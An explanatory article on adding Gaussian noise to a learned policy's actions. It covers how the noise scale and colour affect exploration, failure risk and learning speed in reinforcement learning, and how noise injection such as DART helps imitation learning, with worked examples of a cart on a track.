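# Gaussian action noise around a learned policy, and how its scale affects risk and learning speed

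## What does it mean to add Gaussian noise to a policy's actions?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a system by trial and error. It acts, receives a score, and adjusts its behaviour to score better. When the actions are continuous quantities, such as a torque or a steering angle, the program usually tries new actions by adding a small random number to its chosen action at each time step before executing it. This number, called noise, is drawn from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean zero. Engineers who train controllers by imitation sometimes do the same to an expert's actions, for a different reason. In both cases, someone must choose the size of the noise, which affects how fast the controller improves and how likely it is to break something while it learns.

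### States, actions, rewards and episodes

*Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Raffin, Kober and Stulp, 2020) gives a physical example, a humanoid robot whose neck is an elastic column that four tendons pull into position. The state is the information the controller has at one instant. Here it is sixteen numbers, which give the length of each tendon, the force in each, the neck's current pose and its target pose. The action is the command the controller sends thirty times a second, which consists of four changes in tendon force, each of at most 5 newtons. After each step the controller receives a reward, a number that is higher the closer the neck is to its target, with a small deduction for jerky commands. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the neck reaches the target pose or after 5 seconds (150 steps).

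The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually discounted so that a reward k steps later counts γ^k as much, for some γ a little below 1. A policy is the rule that gives an action for each state. In current work it is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's weights to increase the expected return.

### The noise and its scale

Write μ(s) for the action that the policy gives in state s. With noise, the robot executes

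a_t = μ(s_t) + ε_t,  ε_t ~ N(0, σ²I)

where t counts the steps and ε_t holds one random number per action dimension (four for the neck). The I is the identity matrix. It means that the four numbers are independent of each other and share one standard deviation, σ, which is the noise scale. The rule μ on its own is the mean policy. If every step gets a fresh independent draw, the noise is white; correlated noise tends to keep its sign for several steps.

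σ is easy to interpret because it is in the units of the action. If σ is 1 newton for the neck, about 68% of the perturbations to a tendon lie within 1 newton of the policy's choice and about 95% within 2. Roughly three in a thousand exceed 3 newtons, and a full episode has 600 draws, so one or two perturbations that large per episode are normal. Published values of σ need some care because many papers rescale every action to run from −1 to 1. On that scale, σ = 0.1 would mean half a newton for the neck.

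Using the same σ for every action dimension is often unsuitable. *StructRL* (2026), a method for robot policies that work from images and language, is based on the observation that groups of action dimensions differ in units, range and how dangerous an error is. The simple remedy is to give each dimension its own standard deviation, as Raffin and colleagues do. The standard deviation can also depend on the state, which gives the general form N(μ(s), σ²(s)) that *Scalable Exploration for High-Dimensional Continuous Control via Value-Guided Flow* (2026) uses.

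Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it can push an action past the actuator's limits. If the neck's policy calls for +4.5 newtons and σ is 1 newton, about three draws in ten land above the 5-newton limit, and the software clips them to 5. The noise the robot executes then no longer has mean zero or standard deviation σ. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) reports an extreme case in which about 73% of one Gaussian policy's sampled actions fell outside the valid range in the trajectory analyzed, so many of the executed commands sat at the limits. That policy still scored 897 on average, against 913 for a policy whose distribution cannot leave the range. Heavy clipping therefore doesn't always ruin a controller, but it makes the nominal σ a poor guide to how the machine moves.

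### What the noise is for

The most familiar reason to add noise is to find better actions than the current ones. A learner that only executes μ(s) has no data on what half a newton more would have done. Changes to the policy during training vary the actions somewhat, but the *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum* (2024), which deals with balancing a rod, points out that the learning rate is usually too low for this to add much. Noise improves action coverage, which is how much probability the policy gives to the actions a later learner needs to try. Because different actions lead to different states, noise also improves state coverage, which is how widely the visited states spread over the state space.

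Noise serves a different purpose in imitation learning. As Santana explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), an expert demonstrates the task and the learner trains on the discrepancy between its own behaviour and the demonstrations. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the learner copies the recorded actions by supervised learning. A good expert rarely gets into trouble, so the recordings hold few examples of recovery. Noise on the executed commands pushes the system into unfamiliar states, and the expert's next commands show how to recover. The training label is the action the expert intended, without the noise, because the aim is to copy the expert rather than to find a better action.

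Noise also lets policy-gradient methods estimate how to change the weights, by relating the random part of each action to the rewards that came after it. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) analyses such an estimator for a Gaussian policy with fixed σ. For every action, it multiplies ε_t/σ² by the derivative of μ with respect to the weights and by the discounted rewards that followed. If extra force on the second tendon tends to precede high returns, positive draws get more weight than negative ones, and the update raises the mean force. The estimator needs noise to work, and it works badly with very little, because halving σ halves the noise's effect on the return but leaves all the unrelated randomness in the return as large as before.

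Clipping complicates the calculation, and papers disagree about how much. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), on legged robots that ride skateboards, argues that clipped Gaussian actions bias the gradient and can start a feedback loop, in which a wider distribution puts more samples outside the limits and those samples push the policy further out. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already proposed treating the clipping as part of the environment, so that the policy's action is the unclipped number and the hardware applies the limit afterwards. That argument looks right, provided the algorithm keeps the unclipped sample and evaluates the formula there. It also agrees with *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (2018), which claims that its estimator has lower variance than the conventional one, but not that it removes a bias. Storing the clipped action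 and treating it as a Gaussian draw does introduce bias. Even without that bias, part of the problem raised in the skateboard paper remains, because the return is flat beyond the limit and so gives the policy no reason to move its mean back once it is well outside.

### Noise from outside and noise that the policy learns

Two influential older methods used a deterministic policy and a σ set by hand. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced one of them, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). DDPG trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that follows an action, and shifts μ in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. The gradient comes from the critic, so the noise serves only to vary the data. DDPG used noise that is correlated over time, generated by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, because physical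 bodies have momentum and barely respond to a push that reverses at the next step. With a time step of one, its published σ of 0.2 is the standard deviation of the random term added at each step. These terms accumulate, so the noise as a whole settles at a standard deviation of about 0.38.

DDPG's successor TD3 went back to white noise. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, added Gaussian noise of scale 0.1 to each action and reported that the correlated kind brought no benefit. (TD3 contains a second Gaussian, of scale 0.2, which it adds to actions inside the critic's training target. That one smooths the value estimates and never moves the robot.)

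The alternative is to make σ an output of the policy. In soft actor-critic (SAC), described in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), a network outputs both the mean and the spread for each state. Maximizing reward alone would tend to shrink the spread, so the objective includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness. For a one-dimensional Gaussian the entropy is ½ ln(2πeσ²), which rises with σ. A coefficient called the temperature sets the weight of this bonus relative to reward, and the algorithm tunes it until the average entropy meets a target, which is still chosen by hand. According to *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the target is commonly set to minus the number of action dimensions. For an ordinary Gaussian with equal scales, this gives σ ≈ 0.09 per dimension.

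SAC-type policies usually pass the Gaussian draw through a tanh function, which squeezes it into the range −1 to 1. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) calls this the most common action distribution in continuous control. The scale σ then refers to the draw before squeezing. This hardly matters near the middle of the range, but where the squeezed mean is 0.96, the same small σ moves the action only about 8% as far as it would in the middle. A learned σ can also collapse to zero or grow without bound. *SCRIPT* (2026), a controller for simulated humanoids, prevents both by keeping each standard deviation between a fixed minimum and maximum.

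Off-policy algorithms allow more freedom in choosing the noise than on-policy ones. An on-policy algorithm learns from actions sampled from the current policy, so it needs new data for nearly every update, and the noise has to be part of the policy whose gradient it estimates. An off-policy algorithm stores old steps (DDPG's store held a million) and learns from them even though earlier policies, perhaps with different noise, produced them. Lillicrap and colleagues considered this an advantage because exploration can be treated separately from learning. SAC is also off-policy, although it learns its σ.

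### The policy that gathers data and the policy that goes to work

Engineers commonly switch the noise off when training ends, and Lillicrap, Fujimoto and Raffin and their colleagues all tested their policies without it. But the wear and accidents of training happen while the noise is on. Raffin and colleagues had to stop their run with plain white noise on the robot neck early, because the high-frequency commands were damaging the tendons and would have broken them.

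There is a gap in the returns too. Call the expected return J_σ with the noise on and J_0 with it off. Montenegro and colleagues prove that

|J_0 − J_σ| ≤ L√d σ

where d is the number of action dimensions and L measures how steeply the return can change when the actions change. A learner that maximises J_σ can therefore end up with a policy that isn't the best one for J_0. It loses at most 2L√d σ, and they construct a case in which it loses at least 0.28L√d σ, so apart from the constant the bound cannot be much better. One can picture a walking robot that learns to keep well clear of a ledge because its own noise might tip it over, and goes on taking the long way round after the noise has gone. The ledge also shows the weakness of the bound: where a slightly different action means a fall, L is enormous and the guarantee is worth little. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients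 in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studied the same switch by experiment, with variances from 0.01 to 1, and compared the policy's costs as well as its performance before and after, which matters when the task puts a ceiling on some cost.

### A system small enough to calculate with

The neck is too complicated for hand calculation. A system whose state is a single number will serve better. Under its policy it follows

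x_{t+1} = 0.9 x_t + b ε_t + w_t

Let x be a cart's distance from the middle of a short track, in units that put the ends at −1 and 1. States with |x| > 1 are failure states, where the cart crashes, causing damage and ending the episode. The number b is how strongly an action moves the cart. Its true value is 1, but the learner isn't given this value. The term w_t represents outside disturbances with standard deviation 0.05. The policy is a baseline policy, meaning that it is safe but not optimal. The factor 0.9 already includes the policy's own action. If a disturbance pushes the cart to x = 0.2, the cart returns on average to 0.18, then 0.162, and is about halfway back to the middle after seven steps.

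Noise lets the learner find out how its actions affect the cart. Suppose that the cart stays where it is when left alone, so that x_{t+1} = x_t + b a_t + w_t, and that the policy is μ(x) = −0.1x. With b = 1 and no action noise, x is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, before w_t is added. But a cart with b = 3 that rolls outward by 20% a step when left alone has the same multiplier (1.2 − 0.3), and so does a cart with b = −1 that rolls inward by 20% (0.8 + 0.1). If the action is always exactly −0.1x, the learner can't distinguish the three carts, however much data it collects. Adding noise ε_t to the action shifts the next position by bε_t, so the learner can estimate b from how the cart responds.

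Failure risk is the probability of reaching a failure state while the noisy policy runs for a stated number of steps. Noise adds to this risk directly. At σ = 0.1, the typical spread of x is already more than twice what it is without noise, and at larger scales the cart runs past the end of the track more often. Zhan and colleagues allowed less randomness on two simulated walking robots because these robots fall over easily when their actions are too random.

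Update risk is the probability that a learning step makes the policy worse, judged by the return of the mean policy. It has sources besides the noise scale. Fujimoto and colleagues describe how an inaccurate critic can rate a poor action highly and so reinforce it at the next update. In the cart example, however, the noise scale has a large effect. The learner can test whether b is positive by taking a single step, subtracting 0.9x_t from x_{t+1}, and checking whether the remainder has the same sign as ε_t. If w_t is Gaussian, this test is wrong 44% of the time at σ = 0.01 and 8% of the time at σ = 0.2. (More steps reduce the error at either scale, but the smaller σ needs far more of them.) A learner that got the sign of b wrong would weaken the −0.1x correction in the hope of steadying the cart. If it removed the correction altogether, the cart would follow x_{t+1} = x_t + w_t and drift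 until it hit the end of the track, even with the exploration noise switched off. The larger σ makes that update less likely, but it also causes more crashes while the learner collects its data.

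## Why does a small perturbation lead to new states, and how far does it reach?

At σ = 0.1, a typical noise draw pushes the cart a tenth of the way to the end of its track. The cart wanders more than twice that far because the effects of earlier pushes have not fully faded when the next one comes. How far it wanders depends on how quickly these effects fade, and the same is true of systems with many state variables.

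### How the perturbations add up

Suppose a robot follows its mean policy without noise and passes through some sequence of states. With noise switched on, let δ_t be the difference between the state at step t and the state the robot would otherwise have reached. While the differences are small, a linear approximation to the dynamics and the policy is accurate enough, and it gives

δ_{t+1} ≈ A δ_t + B ε_t

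The matrix B describes how the action affects the next state. The matrix A describes how an existing deviation changes after one step, including the effect of the policy's reaction to it. If the uncontrolled system multiplies a deviation by F and the policy responds with an action of K times the deviation, then A = F + BK. For the cart, F = 1, B = 1 and K = −0.1, which gives the factor 0.9.

A single push ε shifts the state by Bε after one step, by ABε after two and by A²Bε after three. The deviation at step t is the sum of whatever remains of all the pushes so far. Since white noise has independent draws, the products of different draws average to zero and the covariances simply add:

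Cov(δ_t) = σ² Σ_k A^k B Bᵀ (A^k)ᵀ,  k = 0, 1, …, t−1

In code, the sum is easier to compute one step at a time. *Disturbance gallery*, a page of worked examples for control software, uses R_{k+1} = A R_k Aᵀ + BBᵀ, starting from R_0 = 0. Both the sum and this recursion assume that A and B are constant, which is reasonable near a fixed pose. Along a moving trajectory, A and B change from step to step, and a product of the successive A matrices replaces A^k.

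The noise widens the set of visited states without moving its centre. *Pink Noise LQR* (Hollenstein, Zaric and colleagues, 2024) shows that under a fixed linear policy, how the noise is correlated over time affects the expected cost but not the expected trajectory.

In the formula, the noise spreads the state only in directions that the actions influence, either immediately (the columns of B) or after a delay (the columns of AB, A²B and so on). For example, if an arm has to push a block across a table, the entries for the block's position in these matrices are all zero as long as the unperturbed arm stays clear of the block. The calculated spread of the block's position is then zero for every σ. In practice, a large enough deviation brings the gripper into contact with the block, and the linear approximation fails. But the calculation still explains why learning starts slowly on such tasks,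 since the arm has to bump into the block before noise can vary what happens to it.

Among the reachable directions, the state spreads most where the dynamics damp disturbances least. If one unit of action moves the state by one unit, and a deviation in some direction shrinks to λ times its size at each step, the variance in that direction converges to σ²/(1−λ²). The standard deviation is then 1.15σ for λ = 0.5, 2.3σ for λ = 0.9 and 7.1σ for λ = 0.99. With λ = 1, it grows without limit as the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 12σ after 150 steps. The tutorial by McKinstrie, Stirling and Helmy (2021) covers the equivalent cases for noise-driven oscillators. Damped oscillators settle into a steady random motion, while an undamped one keeps gaining energy.

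For the cart, the exploration noise and the outside disturbances both enter the sum, so the standard deviation of x is

√((σ² + 0.0025)/0.19)

where 0.0025 is the variance of the disturbances and 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². This comes to about 0.11 with no exploration noise, 0.26 at σ = 0.1 and 0.47 at σ = 0.2. The cart gets there quickly. After ten steps from the middle of the track, the variance is already 88% of its final value, and from then on a longer episode supplies more samples from the same range of positions without extending the range.

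A policy that stabilises the system better therefore produces data covering a narrower range of states. If the learner strengthened the cart's correction from −0.1x to −0.5x, the spread at σ = 0.1 would fall from 0.26 to 0.13.

### What correlation adds

White noise is inefficient at moving the cart because successive pushes mostly cancel. The simplest remedy is first-order autoregressive noise, usually called AR(1), in which each draw keeps a fraction ρ of the last one:

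ε_t = ρ ε_{t−1} + √(1−ρ²) σ z_t,  z_t ~ N(0, 1)

The square root keeps the standard deviation at σ, so any single action has exactly the same distribution as under white noise. Only the order of the pushes differs. (The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise in DDPG is a process of this type.)

To see the effect, leave out the outside disturbances and write the cart's rule as x_{t+1} = a x_t + ε_t, with a = 0.9. Let V be the long-run variance of x and C the average of x_t ε_t. Squaring the rule and averaging gives V = a²V + σ² + 2aC. White noise has C = 0, because the next push has nothing to do with where the cart is. With correlated noise, a cart that is already to the right probably got there through pushes to the right, and the next push will probably go the same way. Working out C by the same method gives C = ρ(aC + σ²), and therefore

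V = σ²/(1−a²) × (1+aρ)/(1−aρ)

The first factor is the white-noise result. With a = 0.9 and ρ = 0.9, the second is (1 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 9.5. With the disturbances included, the spread of the cart at σ = 0.1 rises from 0.26 under white noise to 0.72 under correlated noise. White noise would need σ ≈ 0.31 to produce the same spread. The increase is smaller in a strongly damped system. For a = 0.5, the same correlated noise multiplies the variance by only 2.6.

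The cart amplifies slow changes in the push and suppresses fast ones, so how far noise moves it depends on how much of the noise's variance lies at low frequencies. For example, a constant push of 0.1 moves the cart to x = 1, ten times the size of the push. If the push alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, the cart only swings between about +0.05 and −0.05.

### The case for pink noise

Coloured noise lets an engineer set how long the pushes last by choosing how the noise's power is spread across frequencies. Its power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β, where β is the colour. White noise has β = 0 and equal power at all frequencies, pink noise has β = 1, and red noise, which resembles Brownian motion, has β = 2. The usual way to generate coloured noise is to draw random Fourier coefficients, scale them by f^(−β/2), transform them into a time series and rescale that to the desired σ. Whereas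 AR(1) noise has one characteristic duration, set by ρ, pink noise has equal power in every octave and so combines long pushes with short ones. This is useful when nobody knows in advance how long a push the task needs.

*Fade to... Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026) compares the reach of white, pink and red noise on a simulated Fetch robot arm driven by noise alone. Each action sets a displacement of the gripper, so nothing damps its position and the displacements accumulate. Over 100 episodes of 50 steps at the same noise scale, the gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red.

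More reach is not always better, though. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (López, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a point wandered for 10,000 steps in a square 2,000 units wide, with the steps drawn from noise of different colours. White noise left the point near the centre, as the square-root rule predicts. With a step size of 1, the spread after 10,000 steps is 100 along each axis, while the walls are 1,000 away. Red noise tended to drive the point to an edge and keep it there. Colours between 0.5 and 1 covered the square best, but white noise would be preferable in a smaller square and red noise in a larger one.

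The main evidence for using pink noise by default comes from *Pink Noise Is All You Need* (Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023), which tested several colours of noise with SAC and with MPO, another off-policy algorithm. Pink noise significantly outperformed white noise and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise across a wide range of tasks. The paper introduces the problem with the mountain car, which starts in a valley, earns a reward at a flag up the slope, and receives a small penalty for every force it applies. The motor is too weak to drive straight up, so the car has to rock back and forth, pushing in one direction for many steps at a time. White noise rarely produces such a sequence. A learner that never reaches the flag receives only penalties for using the motor, so its best response is to leave the motor off.

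Later tests have weakened the general recommendation. *Colored Noise in PPO* (Hollenstein, Martius and Piater, 2023) tested eight noise colours on 16 tasks with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used on-policy algorithm. On average β = 0.5 was best, and pink was significantly worse than the best colour in nine tasks. Some results fit the linear analysis well. White noise was best for keeping an upright pole balanced, where long pushes are of little use. The mountain car did best with β = 1.25, and a point in a U-shaped maze did best with red noise. But white noise was also best for a simulated ant and a simulated swimmer in the U-shaped maze, so the distance to cover can't be the whole explanation.

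PPO does better with weaker correlation, and they suggest this is because an on-policy algorithm assumes its data come from the states the current policy would visit, while correlated noise takes the robot further from those states. Another cause is probably that the policy-gradient estimator relies on independent draws. If the nine pushes after the first mostly point the same way as it does, the learner credits the first with some of their effect.

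Results for off-policy algorithms are mixed too. López and colleagues compared noise colours on 12 tasks, and the moderate ones, including pink, had higher average scores than white noise with SAC but not with TD3. When they paired runs that started from the same random seed, pink beat white no more often than chance. López and Cruz tested manipulation tasks with SAC. On a simple reaching task, the average success rate over training was 0.55 with white noise, 0.67 with pink and 0.66 with red. There was no significant difference on a task in which a robot hand rotates a block. When the arm had to pick up a block and place it, 15 of the 48 coloured settings, many of which changed colour during training, led to significantly slower learning than white noise, possibly because correlated noise holds the gripper open or shut for long periods, which makes it harder to discover a grasp. No setting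 had a significantly higher success rate than white noise by the end of training.

López and Cruz nonetheless prefer red noise for short manipulation tasks, mostly because it is smooth. Learning was about as fast with red noise as with pink, and the jerkiness of the commands fell to 32% of the white-noise level, compared with 53% for pink. They tested it only in simulation, with episodes of at most 100 steps, and removed its slowest components so that it couldn't act as a constant push for a whole episode. Pink noise still seems a sensible first choice for SAC when the robot has to cover some distance and there is no time to test alternatives. The evidence doesn't support using pink noise everywhere, and Hollenstein and colleagues note that wider state coverage can harm learning as well as help it.

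### Rewards that the noise never reaches

Suppose now that the cart's track is much longer and the only reward is at x = 2 or beyond. Under the Gaussian model, the chance of finding it changes enormously with the noise:

| Noise added to the cart's actions | Standard deviation of x | Distance to x = 2, in standard deviations | Share of steps at x ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, σ = 0.1 | 0.26 | 7.8 | 3 in 10¹⁵ |
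| White, σ = 0.2 | 0.47 | 4.2 | 1 in 85,000 |
| AR(1) with ρ = 0.9, σ = 0.1 | 0.72 | 2.8 | 1 in 380 |

At thirty steps a second, white noise with σ = 0.1 would reach the reward about once every 300,000 years. Doubling σ would reduce the average wait to less than an hour.

The policy's small correction causes this. Without the −0.1x term, the cart would follow an ordinary random walk, and even at σ = 0.1 it would drift 2 units from the middle in either direction after about 340 steps on average, or 11 seconds. The time a random walk takes to reach a given distance is proportional to the square of that distance, but when the policy pulls the cart back at every step, the time grows exponentially with the square of the distance.

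*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives a well-known example where this kind of exploration fails. A boat starts at the top left of an N × N grid. At each step it moves down one row and either left or right, so an episode lasts N steps. At the bottom right is a chest that holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. Each move to the right along the way has a reward of −0.01/N. The boat reaches the chest only if it goes right every time. Random moves do this with probability (1/2)^N, so for N = 50 it takes 2⁵⁰ episodes on average, or about 10¹⁵.

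Gaussian noise has the same difficulty if the sign of the action decides the direction. When the mean action is zero, each draw is positive half the time, so the probability of going right N times in a row is again (1/2)^N. The penalty for going right lowers this probability further, because the policy learns to go left. If the mean moves one σ to the left, each draw has only a 16% chance of sending the boat right, and the probability of 50 in a row is about 10⁻⁴⁰. Correlated noise makes long runs more likely, but their probability still falls exponentially with their length. With AR(1) noise at ρ = 0.9, for example, consecutive draws have the same sign 86% of the time.

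Osband and colleagues call the alternative deep exploration, which means choosing an action partly for what it will allow the agent to learn several steps later. An optimistic agent values an unopened chest as if it held treasure, so it goes right wherever it has learned which action does that, and it learns the best policy within N episodes. Their own method draws a plausible estimate of each action's value at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. About half the estimates drawn before the first visit to the chest are optimistic, so this method needs about 2N episodes. Both methods keep the agent heading for one place throughout an episode, which independent draws around a mean action can't do.

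### When simple noise is enough

Most successful continuous-control methods still rely on simple noise, so the grid can't be typical of their tasks. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) looks for conditions under which purely random actions visit everything in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It helps if moves are reversible, meaning that whenever an action leads from one state to another, a matching action leads back with the same probability. Then no state is exponentially rare in the long run, although a narrow bottleneck between two regions can still slow the agent down. Grid mazes satisfy this condition, and the video game Pong does approximately.

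Their counterexample is a chain of n + 1 states in which one action moves the agent a step forward and the other returns it to the start. The far end is n steps away, but a random agent needs on the order of 2^n steps to reach it. The game Montezuma's Revenge has a similar structure because dying sends the player back to the start. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) extended the comparison between theory and practice to more games, including Seaquest and Space Invaders.

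These conditions concern movement alone, but rewards matter just as much. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, analyse a class of methods that includes Gaussian noise around the current best action. A learner using one of these doesn't have to stumble on the optimal policy. It only has to find a better policy than its current one, close enough that the noise often visits the relevant states and actions. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they measure this by

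α = (improvement in return)/√c

where c is how many times more often the better policy, or the current one, visits any state-action pair than the noisy policy does. The learner may choose whichever better policy makes α largest, and the number of episodes it needs grows as 1/α². Take an improvement worth 0.1. If the noisy policy visits everything relevant as often as the better policy does, then c = 1 and 1/α² = 100. If it visits some of it a hundredth as often, 1/α² is 10,000. In the worst case c grows exponentially with the length of the episode, as on Osband's grid.

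For Gaussian noise, closeness depends on σ. An action 3σ from the mean has about 1% of the probability density of the mean action. If a better policy needs such an action at ten steps in a row, the relative density of the sequence is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, compared with 0.64 if each action is only 0.3σ from the mean.

The reward at x = 2 would therefore be easy to find if the return rose steadily along the track. Positions slightly to the right would score slightly better, so the learner would move the mean policy to the right, and the same small noise would then explore around the new position. López and Cruz had rewards only at the goal, but they trained with hindsight experience replay, which relabels stored attempts as if the goal had been a position the robot actually reached later in the episode. After relabelling, an attempt that missed its target by 20 cm becomes a successful example of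 reaching a different position.

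## What does noise during demonstrations teach an imitator?

An imitator doesn't have to find a reward by chance, so it has less use for noise that carries the system far. It needs examples from the states that its own mistakes will lead to, and adding noise to the expert's actions can supply them.

### How small mistakes compound

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) cites an early case, a self-driving car that Pomerleau described in 1989. The car had learned to steer from demonstrations, but tended to drift towards the edge of the road and fail to recover. Drivers who keep to their lane don't demonstrate how to get back from the edge. Roboticists call this problem compounding error, because a small mistake takes the learner slightly outside the demonstrated states, where it is less accurate, so its next mistake is larger.

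The problem can be worse with a cart whose distance from the middle of the track grows by 20% a step when left alone, so that x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + a_t. The expert's policy, a = −0.3x, reduces the multiplier to 0.9. If there are no outside disturbances and every demonstration starts exactly in the middle, the cart never moves, and every recording pairs the position 0 with the action 0. A learner that always outputs zero fits these data perfectly, but under its control a cart that starts at x = 0.01 runs off the track at step 26.

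Errors grow more slowly in the classical analysis, which counts wrong actions. Suppose the learner errs with probability e at each step while among familiar states, and takes only wrong actions once it has left them. Over T steps, it takes up to about eT²/2 wrong actions on average. With e = 0.001 and T = 300, that is 45, compared with 0.3 if the learner were as accurate everywhere as on the demonstrations.

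A 2011 method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) addresses the problem by collecting data while the learner chooses the actions. An expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would take, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, write that in theory this makes error grow linearly with time instead of quadratically. However, a physical robot has to run a bad policy to show where it goes wrong. Laskey and colleagues add that people find the labelling tedious and that frequent retraining takes a lot of computing.

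### Noisy actions, clean labels

With noise injection, the expert still chooses each action, but the robot executes a noisy version and records the intended one. On the unstable cart with σ = 0.1, the position now varies with a standard deviation of 0.23. Every recorded action is exactly −0.3 times the position, so the learner that always outputs zero no longer fits the data.

With larger noise, the same training error leaves less room for error in the learned correction. Suppose the learner's actions after training differ from the expert's by 0.01 on average (root mean square). If the whole difference comes from a wrong slope, the slope is off by 0.01/(2.3σ). The cart stays stable if this error is below 0.1. At σ = 0.1 the slope is off by 0.044, so the multiplier is at most 0.944 and the cart still returns to the middle. At σ = 0.02 the slope can be off by 0.22, which gives a multiplier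 of up to 1.12, and the cart can move farther and farther from the middle even though the training error is the same.

Recording the executed action instead of the intended one would add an error of size σ to every label. Given enough data, these errors average out if the noise is white, but not if it is correlated, because correlated pushes tend to have the same sign as the cart's position. For AR(1) noise with ρ = 0.9, a learner that copied the executed actions would learn a slope of about −0.21 instead of −0.3. Its multiplier would be 0.995, so it would barely hold the cart.

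### DART: noise that resembles the learner's mistakes

The demonstrator still has to choose how large the noise should be and, when actions have several dimensions, how to divide it among them. DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) chooses noise that resembles the trained learner's errors, so that the demonstrations pass through the states the learner will visit.

The argument begins with a bound. Let J be the learner's total imitation loss over T steps, with each step's loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its expected value differs between the noisy expert's trajectories, on which the learner trains, and the learner's own. Laskey and colleagues show that

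|E_expert+noise[J] − E_learner[J]| ≤ T √(½ KL(learner ‖ expert+noise))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions of trajectories. It is infinite if the learner takes actions that the noisy expert never takes. Without noise, a deterministic expert never takes the learner's slightly wrong actions, so the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless. Gaussian noise gives every action some probability, which makes the divergence finite as long as the learner's own actions also have some spread. The paper presents this as proof of an advantage over plain cloning, but the proof is weak because it holds for every σ above zero, however unsuitable. Also, since J can't exceed T, the bound rules nothing out unless the divergence is below 2.

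The more useful result is a rule for choosing the noise. The divergence is small when the learner's actions are likely under the noisy expert. For Gaussian noise, the best covariance is the average of e_t e_tᵀ over the steps, where e_t is the learner's action minus the expert's in the same state. If the learner's errors are mostly in one action dimension, most of the noise goes there.

That average should run over the states the final learner visits, and there is no final learner until the data are in. DART therefore works in rounds:

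1. The expert gives some demonstrations with the current noise, and the robot stores the intended actions.
2. The learner trains on all demonstrations so far.
3. The algorithm computes the covariance Σ̂ of the learner's errors, preferably on demonstrations held out from training.
4. It rescales Σ̂ to the error expected of the final learner, and the next round uses the result.

The rescaling in step 4 is

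Σ = α Σ̂ / (T tr Σ̂)

where tr Σ̂ is the sum of the variances over the action dimensions. Noise with covariance Σ produces a total squared deviation of T tr Σ per episode on average, and the formula sets this equal to α, the engineer's guess at the final learner's total squared error. The measured errors thus determine the shape of the noise, and the guess determines its size. A guess is necessary because the learner's errors on the expert's states usually understate its errors on its own.

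Laskey, Powers and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robust Bed Making using Deep Imitation Learning with DART*, applied the recipe to a robot that picks a point in a camera image at which to grasp a sheet. They collected 10 demonstrations without noise, estimated Σ̂ by cross-validation, and scaled it to an error of about 30 pixels, which they knew from earlier experiments. The noise was wider horizontally, where the position of the sheet's corner varied more. As an example of the scaling, if the errors had standard deviations of 20 pixels horizontally and 10 vertically, the variances would add up to 500. The target is 30² = 900, so both variances would be multiplied by 1.8, giving noise with standard deviations of about 27 and 13 pixels. After 50 demonstrations, the robot covered 96% of the bed even with unfamiliar objects on it, more than 200% better than a hand-written corner detector. Because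 the comparison was with a different kind of system, it doesn't isolate how much of the gain came from the noise.

### How well DART worked

The original experiments used four simulated robots (a hopper, a walker, a half-cheetah and a humanoid), with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning as the expert. To make copying difficult, Laskey and colleagues kept only 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration. DART matched DAgger on all four robots, while plain cloning did worse on the walker and the humanoid. On the humanoid, which has 17 action dimensions, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time. The noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas the policies DAgger ran while collecting data earned over 80% less than the expert.

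Noise of equal size in every dimension did badly in the same tests, which the DART paper took as evidence that the noise needs optimising. But the main problem was probably the noise's size, judging by another experiment in the paper's appendix. That experiment used covariance matrices with random shapes, rescaled to a chosen total variance. With a total of 0.5, the random shapes did as well as DART. With 0.005, or with 5 to 10, the losses could be drastically higher. The equal-sized noise had a variance of 1 in every dimension, which makes a total of 17 on the humanoid, or 34 times the value that worked. A total of 0.5 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.41 per dimension on the hopper and 0.17 on the humanoid.

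Laskey and colleagues also had four people teach a Toyota robot to push clutter aside in a cupboard until it could reach a mustard bottle. Each person gave 10 demonstrations without noise, then 30 more under each method. Policies cloned without added noise succeeded 49% of the time. Success rose to 79% with noise scaled to three times the squared error measured on the first 10 demonstrations, and to 72% with six times. (The 62% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative, since 79 is about 1.6 times 49.) Laskey and colleagues suggest that the larger noise may have been too much for the human teachers, which is plausible. But if each of the four policies per method had 20 tests, there were only 80 tests behind each figure, too few to distinguish 79% from 72%. The difference between either figure and 49% is much more reliable.

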